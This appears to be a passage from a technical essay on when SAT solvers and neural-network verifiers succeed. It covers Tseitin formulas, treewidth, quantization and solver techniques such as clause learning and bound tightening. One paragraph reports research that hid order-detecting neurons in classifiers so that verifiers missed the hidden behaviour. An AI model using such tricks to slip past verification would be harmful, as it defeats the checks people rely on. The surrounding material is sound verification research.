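A parity constraint states whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. Designed circuits contain many of them, since the sum bit of an adder is the parity of its inputs, and error-correcting codes and ciphers use them heavily. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, each constraint is a linear equation such as x + y + z = 1. Gaussian elimination, the method taught at school for simultaneous equations, solves a system of these equations in polynomial time.

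The best-known hard examples are Tseitin formulas. One such formula uses a network of 100 points, with three links at each point and a variable for each of the 150 links. The three variables at one point must have an odd sum, and those at each of the other 99 points must have an even sum. Adding all 100 equations leaves 0 = 1, because every variable appears twice and cancels. Gaussian elimination therefore needs at most 99 additions to refute the system.

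Each of the 100 constraints takes only four clauses, so the formula has 400. But when a proof adds the equations for half of the points, the result is one equation over all the links between that half and the other. If 20 links cross, this equation takes 2^19 clauses, or more than 500,000. In an expander network, the number of links between the halves grows with the network's size, however one divides the points. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs for suitable expanders. Short proofs exist for a chain or a narrow strip of points, where few links cross any cut made across it.

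Some solvers deal with this by recognising groups of clauses that encode parity constraints and applying Gaussian elimination to those constraints. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) applies the same idea before solving, as part of a method that makes several kinds of solver faster at equivalence checking. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes specialised solvers for a set of multiplier problems on which the baseline solver settled none of four test instances. These solvers either detect parity constraints or recover the adders and write the proof in linear inequalities.

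### Easy problems that nobody shaped for a solver

Debian, a collection of free software, offered nearly 70,000 packages in its 2025 release. Thousands of volunteers maintain them, and each package lists others it needs or cannot coexist with. If package A needs B or C, that requirement becomes the clause (not A or B or C). If A conflicts with D, the clause is (not A or not D).

Deciding whether a package can be installed is NP-complete. A SAT formula can be encoded by giving each variable two packages, one for "true" and one for "false", that can't be installed together. Each clause also gets a package, which needs at least one of the packages for its literals. A final package needs all the clause packages, so it can be installed only if the formula is satisfiable. Yet openSUSE, a version of Linux, has used a SAT solver to install packages since 2008, and users seldom notice that the problem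 is NP-complete.

The Linux kernel provides another example. The options that users can switch on or off when they build it depend on each other in complicated ways. For one version, these dependencies form a formula with about 6,900 variables and 344,000 clauses. Jia Liang, Vijay Ganesh and colleagues studied formulas of this kind in 2015 and found them easy to solve, mainly because most variables can take either value at most points in the search, so the solver rarely has to undo a choice.

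Solvers also work on much existing software. Microsoft's testing tool SAGE runs a Windows program, records the conditions at its branches, and asks a solver for an input that would make the program take a different branch. Between 2010 and 2013, Microsoft logged more than 3.4 billion solved constraints from hundreds of applications that were not written with solvers in mind. This is evidence that solvers are useful here, but not that every such query is easy, because a testing tool can give up on a slow query and try another, and can simplify difficult expressions by using values recorded during the run.

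All of these examples involve some design. People wrote every package and program, and Debian's maintainers look for packages that nobody can install. But no one arranged the whole so that a solver could handle it, and no one understands it the way Intel's engineers understood their execution cluster.

| | Solvers usually succeed | Solvers usually fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed as a whole** | Synthesised circuits compared with their RTL; optimised multipliers compared with the right template | Laws of multiplication beyond small widths; inversion of full hash functions; parity constraints on expanders, without Gaussian elimination |
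| **Not designed as a whole** | Package dependencies; kernel options; many queries about existing software | Random formulas at the hardest ratio of clauses to variables |

All four cells have entries, so design is neither necessary nor sufficient for solvers to succeed. The objection that nobody designs the inside of a trained network therefore removes one reason to expect verification to be easy, but it does not show that verification must be hard.

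### The short-proof hypothesis

The cases suggest that a solver succeeds when the formula has a short proof in the solver's form of reasoning and the solver can find that proof through small steps, each depending on only a few earlier facts. Design often helps because it creates such proofs, as when synthesis leaves matching signals in two versions of an adder.

Whether a system of parity constraints is hard depends on the solver. The same system has a refutation of 99 additions in one form of reasoning and only exponentially long ones in another. Multiplication is similar. Liew notes that algebra can prove (xy)z = x(yz) as an equation between whole numbers in roughly n² steps, whereas resolution needs exponentially many. Nobody knows whether short proofs exist for individual output bits, so these may be hard even for algebra.

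The law xy = yx shows why the hypothesis needs both conditions, because it has a proof of polynomial length but solvers do not find it. Optimised multipliers also support the second condition. Comparing a multiplier with a suitable template gives the solver small steps to follow, but a template that adds the partial products differently from the multiplier makes those steps hard to find.

The hypothesis has trouble explaining satisfiable formulas, because they have no refutation. The solver can find a kernel configuration because there are many solutions. For a hash function, the message is a short certificate, but the solver still cannot find it. The hypothesis could be extended to say that difficulty depends on how easily the solver refutes its wrong choices. Kernel options leave few wrong choices to refute, while in a hash function a wrong choice of message bits may not produce a contradiction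 until the solver has fixed most of the others. This extension is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test.

SAT solvers can also find some long proofs. In 2016 researchers used them to prove that however the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are split into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and finding it took about two days on 800 processor cores. "Short" therefore has to mean short enough for the available computers, and that limit can't be read off theorems about how proof length grows.

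A more serious problem is that half of the hypothesis is true by definition for unsatisfiable formulas, because every fast CDCL run is a short resolution proof. The hypothesis predicts something only if researchers can identify easy proofs before running the solver. Small proofdoors are meant to make this possible, but they are hard to find. Singh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide for every family of formulas whether the family has proofs of polynomial length. For now, the hypothesis is better at explaining known results than at predicting new ones. It does at least shift the question from who designed a system to which facts about it a solver could prove quickly and reuse.

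## What structure a trained network gives a solver

A solver needs facts that it can prove quickly and reuse. Critics of the inference from SAT to neural networks doubt that a trained network supplies any. They describe these networks as dense, continuous and unstructured, which are three claims about what a verifier has to work with, and each needs its own answer.

### Dense layers have large treewidth

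A graph with a point for each neuron and an edge for each nonzero weight shows how fully connected layers affect treewidth. In two neighbouring layers of widths n and m, with n no larger than m, every point in one layer has an edge to every point in the other, and no edges run within a layer.

Merging two linked points, or deleting a point, never raises the treewidth of a graph. So if merging and deleting points turns the two layers into a graph of known treewidth, the layers have at least that treewidth. Suppose the layers are a1, a2, a3 and b1, b2, b3. Merging a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 gives two points that are linked, because a1 was linked to b2. Both are also linked to a3 and b3, which are linked to each other. All four points are then linked to each other, so this graph has treewidth 3. In general, if the narrower layer has n points, deleting the wider layer's extra points and making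 n − 1 mergers leaves n + 1 points that are all linked, so the treewidth is at least n.

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks are small by current standards, but each of their six hidden layers has 50 neurons, so their treewidth is at least 50. It is at most 99, because a solver can process the network two neighbouring layers at a time. Even if each neuron could take only two values, a table for 50 of them would have about 10^15 entries.

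Convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, restore some locality. Each neuron takes input only from a small window of the image, often 3 by 3 positions, so distant parts of the image have no direct links. But a layer has one neuron per channel at each position, and each takes input from every channel in the window. With 64 channels and a 3 by 3 window, the 64 neurons at one position share 576 inputs, which alone makes the treewidth at least 64. Many image classifiers also end in fully connected layers.

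So if such networks are easy to verify, the reason can't be low treewidth, just as it can't be for many industrial formulas.

### Narrow networks can still be hard

A network with four neurons per layer has a treewidth of at most 7, however deep it is. A treewidth this low guarantees that a SAT formula can be solved quickly, but verifying networks is NP-complete even at width four. The SAT algorithm keeps a table of the values that a few variables can take, which doesn't work for neurons because their outputs can take infinitely many values.

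The proof in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* exploits this by packing a whole assignment into one input. It writes "true" as the digit 1 and "false" as the digit 3 in base 4, so the assignment true, false, true becomes

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

The network then extracts the digits one at a time, using extra depth where other hardness proofs use extra width. With the digits 1 and 3, valid inputs lie either between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1, so the function that extracts the first digit can rise gradually in the gap. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. Another part of the network, two neurons wide, detects inputs that are not close to any valid code.

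At width one, verification takes polynomial time because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. The complexity at widths two and three is still open for arbitrary real inputs.

The construction needs very precise numbers. A 32-bit floating-point input holds about a dozen base-4 digits, so a network on ordinary hardware could not decode a long assignment from it. But the theorem means that the guarantee for formulas of low treewidth does not extend to real-valued networks.

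### Modularity in trained networks

Dense connections also leave little room for communities. A neuron with five inputs gives one linear constraint on six variables, so a graph that links variables in the same constraint links all six to each other. The graph has 15 edges and 30 edge ends. Splitting the points into halves leaves 3 edges and 15 edge ends in each half, so

Q = 2 × (3/15 − (15/30)²) = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

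Putting all six in one community gives 0, which is better than splitting them.

Stacking layers raises modularity, but for a reason unrelated to training. Suppose the six hidden layers of a collision-avoidance network are grouped into three pairs of adjacent layers, ignoring the few inputs and outputs. Three of the five blocks of weights then lie inside a pair, so the graph of weights has modularity Q = 0.6 − 0.34 = 0.26. In a very deep network of constant width, using longer groups of layers would bring Q close to 1. This is true even of networks of width four, so high modularity does not guarantee that a network is easy to verify, just as it does not guarantee that a formula is easy to solve.

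*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) examined what training contributes by comparing trained networks with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The researchers used the absolute size of each weight as the strength of its edge, divided each network into 12 clusters, and computed the normalized cut. Divided by 12, this score is roughly the share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster, so a lower share means more distinct clusters.

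| Network | Share leaving, as trained | Share leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| The same, after deleting 90% of the weights | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| The same, also trained with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |
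| Inception-V3, photographs | 24.2% | 24.5% |

(Dropout switches off random neurons during training.)

Training seems to create clusters in many of these networks. Each of the fully connected networks in the first three rows was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies, and each of the three photograph classifiers was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100. The differences are small, though. Inception-V3 has by far the most distinct clusters, but its shuffled copies have nearly the same score, so the clusters come from its architecture. Some training methods left networks much less clusterable than their shuffled copies.

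The clusters also seem to depend on the network learning something. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 randomly labelled random images, too many to memorise, and these networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Of ten networks trained to classify small photographs, one was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all 320 of theirs.

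Industrial SAT formulas typically have a modularity of about 0.8. By a rough comparison, the fully connected digit classifiers had a modularity of only about 0.33 when Filan and colleagues divided them into two clusters instead of 12. About 83% of the edge weight stayed within the clusters, but two clusters of equal weight would keep 50% by chance. The shuffled copies scored just as high.

These figures describe the weights, not the constraints that a verifier derives from them, and Filan and colleagues did not measure verification times. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) adds that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from modularity in engineering. Engineers can state what a module does and prove that it works as stated. A cluster of neurons may have no function that anyone can state, and a verifier would then have nothing to prove about the cluster and couldn't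 treat it as a separate component.

### Real numbers mostly help the verifier

Continuity helps a solver because, once the phases are known, one linear program covers all the inputs at once, even though a network with real inputs has infinitely many. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, which a verifier can treat as five real variables instead of the 160 bits needed to store them as 32-bit numbers. Linear relaxation also benefits from continuity, because its inequalities hold for every number between two bounds.

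Much of this advantage disappears when a verifier has to describe the network exactly as it runs. Developers often quantize a network before deploying it, replacing its numbers with integers of a few bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, explain that a quantized neuron rounds its weighted sum down to the nearest step and caps the result at a maximum. Its graph is a staircase with 256 flat steps at 8 bits, compared with two straight pieces for an ordinary ReLU, and the number of steps doubles with every additional bit. Methods based on linear programming become extremely inefficient on such functions.

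A property that holds for the real-valued network may fail after quantization, so verifying the real-valued version isn't enough. Henzinger and colleagues reported that tools for quantized networks could only handle much smaller networks than tools for real-valued networks could. Their improvements made exact verification of quantized networks up to three orders of magnitude faster.

They also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than any NP-complete problem, when the output condition can use bitwise operations. The proof encodes formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that ..." using numbers with one bit for each combination of values the "for every" variables can take, so 30 such variables require numbers of about a billion bits. The theorem allows this because it counts only the digits needed to write the bit-width, and 2^30 takes 31 binary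 digits.

An 8-bit network contains no numbers of that size. Its inputs are short enough to write down and it can be evaluated in polynomial time, so a counterexample is a short certificate and the problem is in NP again. The staircase therefore explains why actual quantized networks are hard to verify better than the theorem does.

### Floating-point sums depend on their order

A further problem with floating-point networks is that the order of addition can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53, while computing 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Processors and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in whatever order is fastest, and that order can differ between machines or even between runs.

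Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neurons that detect the order or precision of a calculation and added them to a handwritten-digit classifier so that they could change its answers. One version classified 98.11% of images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when the same processor and software handled one at a time. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of their five networks.

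A verifier that covers every possible order of addition would need to find the orders that give the smallest and largest sums. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, but they haven't proved it. If the order is fixed and known, interval arithmetic gives valid bounds when it uses the same order and precision, with correct rounding. So engineers could avoid much of the difficulty by controlling how the network runs. The researchers designed these networks to deceive verifiers, so their results don't show how often rounding changes the answers of an ordinary trained network.

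### Unstable neurons form a strong backdoor

Trained ReLU networks have a form of structure that every complete verifier can use, contrary to the claim that they are unstructured. Their unstable neurons are a strong backdoor, because once the verifier has fixed the phases of these neurons, the remaining problem is a linear program. If there are k unstable neurons, the verifier has to solve at most 2^k linear programs.

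Verifying a network with k unstable neurons takes at most 2^k linear programs. For k = 20 that is 1,048,576 programs, which one processor could solve in just under three hours at a hundredth of a second each. For k = 50 the same processor would need more than 350,000 years. The number of stable neurons affects only how long each program takes. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) generalises the count to neurons with any number of linear pieces, where making one unstable neuron stable divides the worst case by the number of pieces.

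SAT researchers have to search for small backdoors, and the search can take longer than solving the formula. A network verifier gets one as a by-product of computing bounds. This backdoor may not be the exact set of unstable neurons, because *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. But the verifier can treat every neuron it can't prove stable as unstable, and the resulting set, though larger than necessary, is still a strong backdoor.

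Counting stable neurons as unstable can make the bound much worse. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) counted the unstable neurons in a network for handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. An exact verifier found about 278 on average. Simple interval arithmetic gave about 320, and the 41 or so extra neurons multiply the bound by roughly two trillion.

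Even the exact count gives a bound of 2^278, which is as useless as the bound from the inputs of a large multiplier. The backdoor explains why verification is easy when few neurons are unstable, so it matters how many usually are. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports the share of stable neurons in three image classifiers. With either of two standard methods for training robust networks, between 21% and 30% of the neurons were unstable in two of the classifiers, and between 47% and 58% in the third, when each pixel could change by 2/255. For larger changes, the unstable share rose to between 51% and 97%.

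The proportion of properties the verifier could prove fell at the same time. In the third classifier, it fell from 24% to 1% with one training method and from 9% to 0.5% with the other. This fits the backdoor explanation, but larger changes also loosen the bounds and make some properties false, so the number of unstable neurons may not be the main cause.

Other training methods can keep many more neurons stable, but if even 1% of a million neurons are unstable, the bound is still 2^10,000. For the backdoor to support premise 4, either the number of unstable neurons would have to stay small as networks grow, or verifiers would have to reach an answer without fixing most of them.

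A verifier can often avoid fixing every unstable neuron, because the neurons' phases depend on each other. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), fixing the first neuron as active also makes the second inactive, so one of the two unstable neurons is already a strong backdoor. A verifier can also stop before fixing a whole backdoor if its bounds already prove the property.

### Having few inputs is not enough

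The number of inputs also limits how many combinations of phases can occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron changes phase along a line in the input plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. So at most 5,051 of the 2^100 combinations are possible, and a verifier could solve one linear program for each.

For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to n^(h × d). For the collision-avoidance networks, this is 50^30, or about 10^51. That is far smaller than 2^300, which is about 10^90, but it is still far more regions than any computer could check.

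A better algorithm might confine the exponential growth to the number of inputs, d, with a running time of, say, 2^d × n³. With five inputs, it would be fast even for large networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such algorithm exists, even for networks with a single hidden layer, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. The proof translates the problem of finding a group of mutually linked points in a graph into the problem of verifying a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to the size of the group.

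Under the stronger assumption that SAT with three literals per clause takes exponential time, enumerating the regions is essentially optimal. By contrast, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output takes time (d + 1)^d multiplied by a polynomial, so the exponential part depends only on d.

Froese and colleagues note that low dimensions matter partly because researchers often assume realistic data lie close to a surface with few dimensions. This doesn't directly make local robustness easier to verify, because a query about an image of 28 by 28 pixels usually lets every pixel change separately, so it has 784 inputs even if real images vary in far fewer ways. The theorems rule out only a guarantee based on the number of inputs alone, and trained networks may have other properties that make them easier to verify.

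### VeriStable and the comparison with industrial SAT

VeriStable's starting clauses can't have the resemblance to industrial SAT formulas that its developers, Duong and colleagues, claim. The starting clause for a neuron with phase variable v amounts to (v or not v), which links v to no other variable. A graph of these clauses therefore has no edges, and its modularity is undefined. Only the clauses learned from conflicts could have the resemblance, and Duong and colleagues do not apply any of the structural measures used for SAT to those clauses.

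The indirect evidence comes from tests that switched the verifier's features on and off. The tests used 51 problems for which some verifier had eventually proved the property, out of 90 that two other verifiers had failed to solve within 200 seconds.

| Features switched on | Problems solved out of 51 |
|---|---|
| None (NeuralSAT) | 4 |
| Detection of stable neurons | 6 |
| Parallel search | 14 |
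| Parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| Parallel search and detection of stable neurons | 38 |
| All three | 48 |

We learn little about structure from parallel search, since any search that splits into independent cases can use more processors. Restarts are more relevant, because the verifier abandons its current choices but keeps the clauses it has learned. Restarts let the verifier solve three more problems in one comparison and ten more in the other. This suggests that bad early choices slow the search and that some learned clauses may remain useful under different choices, as in industrial SAT. But a restart could also help by giving the verifier another chance to choose well. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, because it didn't test restarts that discard the learned clauses.

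Detecting stable neurons made the largest difference when combined with parallel search, raising the number of solved problems from 14 to 38. After fixing some phases, the verifier uses linear programming to check whether other neurons can still change phase, and it doesn't split on those that can't. Few neurons were settled this way on average, but the number varied widely. Most of the benefit came early in the search, where each settled neuron removes the most cases.

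This is good evidence that the phases in these trained networks depend on each other in ways a verifier can use. The dependence comes from the weights and the input set, through the linear constraints, and the verifier finds it without any clauses. As with unit propagation in SAT, one choice can force others, but that does not make the clauses similar. One could test the original claim by collecting the clauses that VeriStable learns on a trained network and on a copy with shuffled weights, then comparing their community structure with that of clauses learned on industrial formulas.

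## Which solver techniques carry over to neural networks

SAT-solving techniques may work on queries about neural networks even if those queries have little in common with industrial SAT formulas. A verifier can learn from failed cases, restart its search or reuse earlier work on any query. Researchers have built network versions of most of the techniques behind modern SAT solvers, and their experiments give some idea of how much each one helps.

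### Clause learning

A network verifier that learns clauses gives each ReLU neuron a Boolean variable for its phase. When it finds that a combination of phases can't lead to a counterexample, it records a clause that forbids the combination. The simplest clause lists every phase fixed so far, but in a search that never revisits a case, it excludes only what the verifier has already refuted. If the verifier leaves out the phases that had no part in the refutation, the clause can also rule out combinations the verifier hasn't tried.

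A CDCL solver identifies the irrelevant choices by resolution, because every forced value has a clause as its reason. PICID, a verifier by Isac and colleagues, gets the same information from linear programming. It combines the SAT solver CaDiCaL with Marabou, an established network verifier that handles the linear constraints. When a linear program has no solution, Marabou can prove this with a list of multipliers. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results gives an equation that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy. PICID checks which bounds this proof depends on, traces each one back to the query or to a phase that the verifier fixed, and puts only those phases into the clause.

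In their small example network, one neuron receives 2·i2 + i3 and outputs f2, another receives i1 − i2 and outputs f1, and the network outputs f2 − f1. All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output can be −2 or less. Suppose the verifier fixes the neuron with output f1 as active, so that f1 = i1 − i2. A ReLU never outputs less than it receives, so f2 is at least 2·i2 + i3. Therefore

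f2 − f1 ≥ 3·i2 + i3 − i1 ≥ −1,

which rules out −2. This argument needs the phase of one neuron and works in either phase of the other. PICID learns that the first neuron cannot be active, and this clause would hold whatever other phases the verifier had fixed. If that neuron is inactive instead, f1 is 0 and the output is f2, which is at least 0. The second failure gives the opposite clause, and the two together prove the property.

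Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format but does not learn clauses. The table covers unsatisfiable queries, where the task is to prove that no counterexample exists. The speed-ups were measured on the queries that every tested verifier solved.

| Networks | Hidden neurons | Proved by Marabou | Proved by PICID | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
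| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 82 | 95 | 2.3 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 64 to 198 | 7 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 202 | 246 | 5.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 512 to 1,024 | 165 | 209 | 4.6 |

PICID proved 558 queries in total, 22% more than Marabou's 456. On satisfiable queries, PICID was two to three times faster on three of the benchmarks, but on the digit classifiers it was slower and found 25 counterexamples to Marabou's 36. This is understandable, since learned clauses help a verifier exclude cases more than they help it find a counterexample.

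Clause learning made a far bigger difference in SAT. Donald Knuth's solver with clause learning settled 98 formulas on the 2019 computer, while his solver without it settled only four. The comparison is rough, because Marabou already has methods for tightening bounds that a plain DPLL solver lacks. The gain in the table may also not come from the learned clauses alone, because PICID chooses neurons to split on partly by VSIDS, a SAT-solving rule that favours variables involved in recent conflicts.

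A fivefold speed-up helps little if the work doubles with each unstable neuron, because the solver can then handle only about two more of them in the same time. Clause learning would matter much more if its advantage grew with the size of the network. The table shows no such trend. The gains are largest on the 128-neuron classifiers and the digit classifiers, but the four benchmarks differ in too many other ways to settle whether size matters.

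### Reusing conflicts across queries

Verification often means solving many similar problems. The chip-verification method IC3 sends a SAT solver a long series of small queries about the same circuit. The solver can keep the clauses it learned from one query for the next, because adding constraints to a formula never makes a learned clause false.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to networks by reusing conflicts from earlier queries. Suppose a verifier is looking for the largest change to an image that leaves its classification intact. It first allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1 and learns that no misclassified image in this range makes neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. It records that combination as a conflict. The conflict still holds when the verifier tries 0.05, because every image within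 0.05 is also within 0.1. A conflict learned at 0.05 might not hold at 0.1, so as the search moves up and down, the verifier reuses conflicts only from queries with a larger range.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

- For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the verifier had to find the largest safe change to within 0.001. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and raised the number of finished images from 160 to 185.
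- For a spacecraft docking system, the verifier checked conditions on a network that certifies the controller's safety. It split the input region in two whenever a query timed out, and each half inherited the conflicts of the whole. Reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.
- For traffic signs, the verifier looked for a small set of pixels that fixes the classification whatever the other pixels are. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that it could reuse. On these, the average set shrank from 848.5 pixels to 844.2.

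The docking experiment produced 680 queries, but the researchers excluded 189 easier ones from the result because the verifier solved them without splitting and so had nothing to reuse. The average speed-up over the whole process would be smaller than 1.92× unless those queries took almost no time.

A learned conflict also depends on the network's weights. Retraining usually changes all of them, so no conflict is guaranteed to remain valid. When engineers revise one module of a chip, by contrast, a solver can in principle keep every clause it derived from the unchanged modules. In the docking experiment, a training program changed the certificate network after each round of counterexamples, and the solver reused a query's conflicts only on that query's subregions.

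### Expensive steps and long conflicts

Learned clauses help SAT solvers so much partly because each step of the search is fast. After assigning a value to a variable, the solver checks only the clauses that the new value might affect, and most of these checks take a few memory operations. The solver can therefore reach thousands of conflicts a second and learn from each one.

Fixing the phase of one neuron can change the range of every neuron in later layers. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. To bound a neuron in the last hidden layer by linear relaxation, a verifier can express it in terms of the previous layer, then the one before that, and so on back to the inputs. Each full layer along the way takes 50 × 50 multiplications, for a total of about 10,000 for this neuron. Upper bounds for all 300 hidden neurons take about 1.3 million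 multiplications, and lower bounds take as many again. After fixing a neuron's phase, the verifier can keep the old bounds for earlier layers but has to recompute the rest. Solving linear programs instead usually takes more computation.

In the experiment on handwritten digits, Elsaleh and colleagues recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image over 233.5 seconds with Marabou, about one every two seconds. In a study of how learned clauses change a formula's communities, MiniSat ran to 100,000 conflicts on each formula. The gap in conflicts may be smaller for the leading network verifiers, which are faster than Marabou.

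Conflicts can also be less useful in neural network verification. A SAT conflict often follows from a few clauses about neighbouring gates, whereas a bound on a network's output usually sums small contributions from many neurons. Suppose a bound is 2 above the threshold, and fixing any one of 50 neurons as active lowers it by 0.05. The verifier can refute a case once 40 of the 50 are active, so every clause it learns includes 40 neurons. Excluding all such cases would take a clause for each choice of 40 neurons out of 50, or about 10 billion clauses. The single inequality "at most 39 of these neurons are active" would exclude the same cases.

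Multiplication caused the same trouble for SAT solvers, because an equation between sums of carries takes one line of algebra but an enormous number of clauses. Real networks are less uniform than this example. If a few neurons affect the bound much more than the rest, a verifier that splits on those first may learn short clauses.

Unneeded phases make clauses weaker still. A clause that contains k neurons excludes one in 2^k combinations of phases, so ten unnecessary neurons reduce the number it excludes by a factor of 1,024. Elsaleh and colleagues did not minimise their conflicts. With 107 conflicts per image, an inherited conflict closed a branch or forced a phase only about eight times. Clauses like PICID's, which leave out irrelevant phases, might do so more often.

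### Restarts, parallel search and stable neurons

NeuralSAT already learns clauses. VeriStable adds three techniques adapted from other parts of a SAT solver, and these raised the number of problems solved from 4 to 48 out of 51.

SAT solvers can also search in parallel, but their processors often finish at different times and then have to coordinate. VeriStable takes a group of open cases, advances each by one split, and waits until all have finished. It then pools the resulting conflicts before starting the next round. The cases take about equally long, so the processors spend little time idle.

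VeriStable restarts when it has processed too many cases or has too many left, and then splits on neurons in a different order. Restarting makes it repeat some of its search. When Duong and colleagues added restarts to the other two techniques, the 23 easiest problems took longer, but the average time fell from 431 to 330 seconds because many harder problems finished sooner.

Detecting stable neurons serves the same purpose as unit propagation, but finding each forced phase may require solving an optimisation problem. This takes a lot of computation, so VeriStable checks only a limited number of neurons, starting with those whose known range extends least beyond 0 on one side.

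These gains look larger than they would on an ordinary set of problems, because the benchmark leaves out every problem that either of two competing verifiers, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, solved within 200 seconds. This biases the comparison against them, although removing easy problems is a sensible way to study a verifier's search.

Of the 51 problems, VeriStable solved 48 and α,β-CROWN solved 40. On the other benchmarks, which came from the 2022 competition, each proved 392 properties, while VeriStable found 136 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 133. The claim that VeriStable was the best verifier of its time therefore depends almost entirely on the filtered problems. The comparison with NeuralSAT is fairer because the filtering did not use NeuralSAT, although the factor of twelve on hard problems may not hold for easy ones.

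### Tighter bounds on graphics processors

α,β-CROWN has won the annual verification competition every year since 2021. It searches by branch and bound, but most of its techniques serve to compute better bounds or to compute them faster.

The earlier example z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, shows what α and β do. The task is to prove that z is at most 0.6. An upper bound on z needs a line above ReLU(x), such as (x + 1)/2, and a line below ReLU(x − 0.5). Any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 lies below it, so

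z ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side can reach 1 when α = 0 and 1.5 when α = 1. When α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and leave 0.75, the best bound that the triangle relaxation allows. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, which makes small repeated improvements much like the method that trains networks, so it can tighten its bounds without calling a linear programming solver.

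β lets the verifier use what it knows about a case after a split. Take the case x ≤ 0.5, where the second neuron is inactive and z is at most (x + 1)/2. This bound is 1 at x = 1, but x = 1 is outside the case. The quantity 0.5 − x is never negative within the case, so the verifier may add β(0.5 − x) to the bound for any β that is not negative. With β = 0.5, the x terms cancel again and the bound falls to 0.75.

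Both steps use the same operations as running a network, and graphics processors perform these operations very fast for many cases at once. This partly makes up for the large amount of computation each step needs.

In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the input set where a bound already proves the property. In the example, the bound (x + 1)/2 is at most 0.6 whenever x is at most 0.2. Only the values from 0.2 to 1 remain, and there the first neuron is always active. With α = 1, the bound becomes x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves the property. Clipping thus avoids the split that the triangle relaxation alone needed. In its description for the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team writes that the method can cut running time by more than half on networks that certify a controller's stability. This figure is the team's own and comes from a favourable type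 of problem.

α,β-CROWN learns from failed cases too. It adds linear inequalities about neuron phases, known as cutting planes, to its bounds, and one of its components infers such inequalities from cases that the search has refuted. An inequality can tighten the bound in every later case, even where a clause would not yet force any phase. So this technique from SAT solving has carried over most successfully in a form that suits linear bounds.

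The tools differ in many ways, so it is hard to say exactly how much of α,β-CROWN's lead comes from its bounds. Comparing PICID with NeuralSAT is informative because both learn clauses. Isac and colleagues ran them on 180 queries about the collision-avoidance networks, with 90 minutes per query and no graphics processors. PICID solved 137, or 155 when it used 16 processor cores in parallel, while NeuralSAT solved all 180. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's speed to fast bounding methods, which PICID leaves out because their results are hard to turn into detailed proofs.

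VeriStable computes its bounds with a library that α,β-CROWN's developers wrote and also use in their own verifier. Its strong results are therefore evidence of what SAT techniques can add to good bounds, but not that they can replace good bounds. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bounds, GPUs and branch-and-bound.

### Shared benchmarks and competitions

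SAT solvers improved partly because their developers had a common file format, large public collections of formulas and regular competitions. The verification competition, VNN-COMP, has provided the same things for neural network verifiers since 2020. Organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. In 2025 a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

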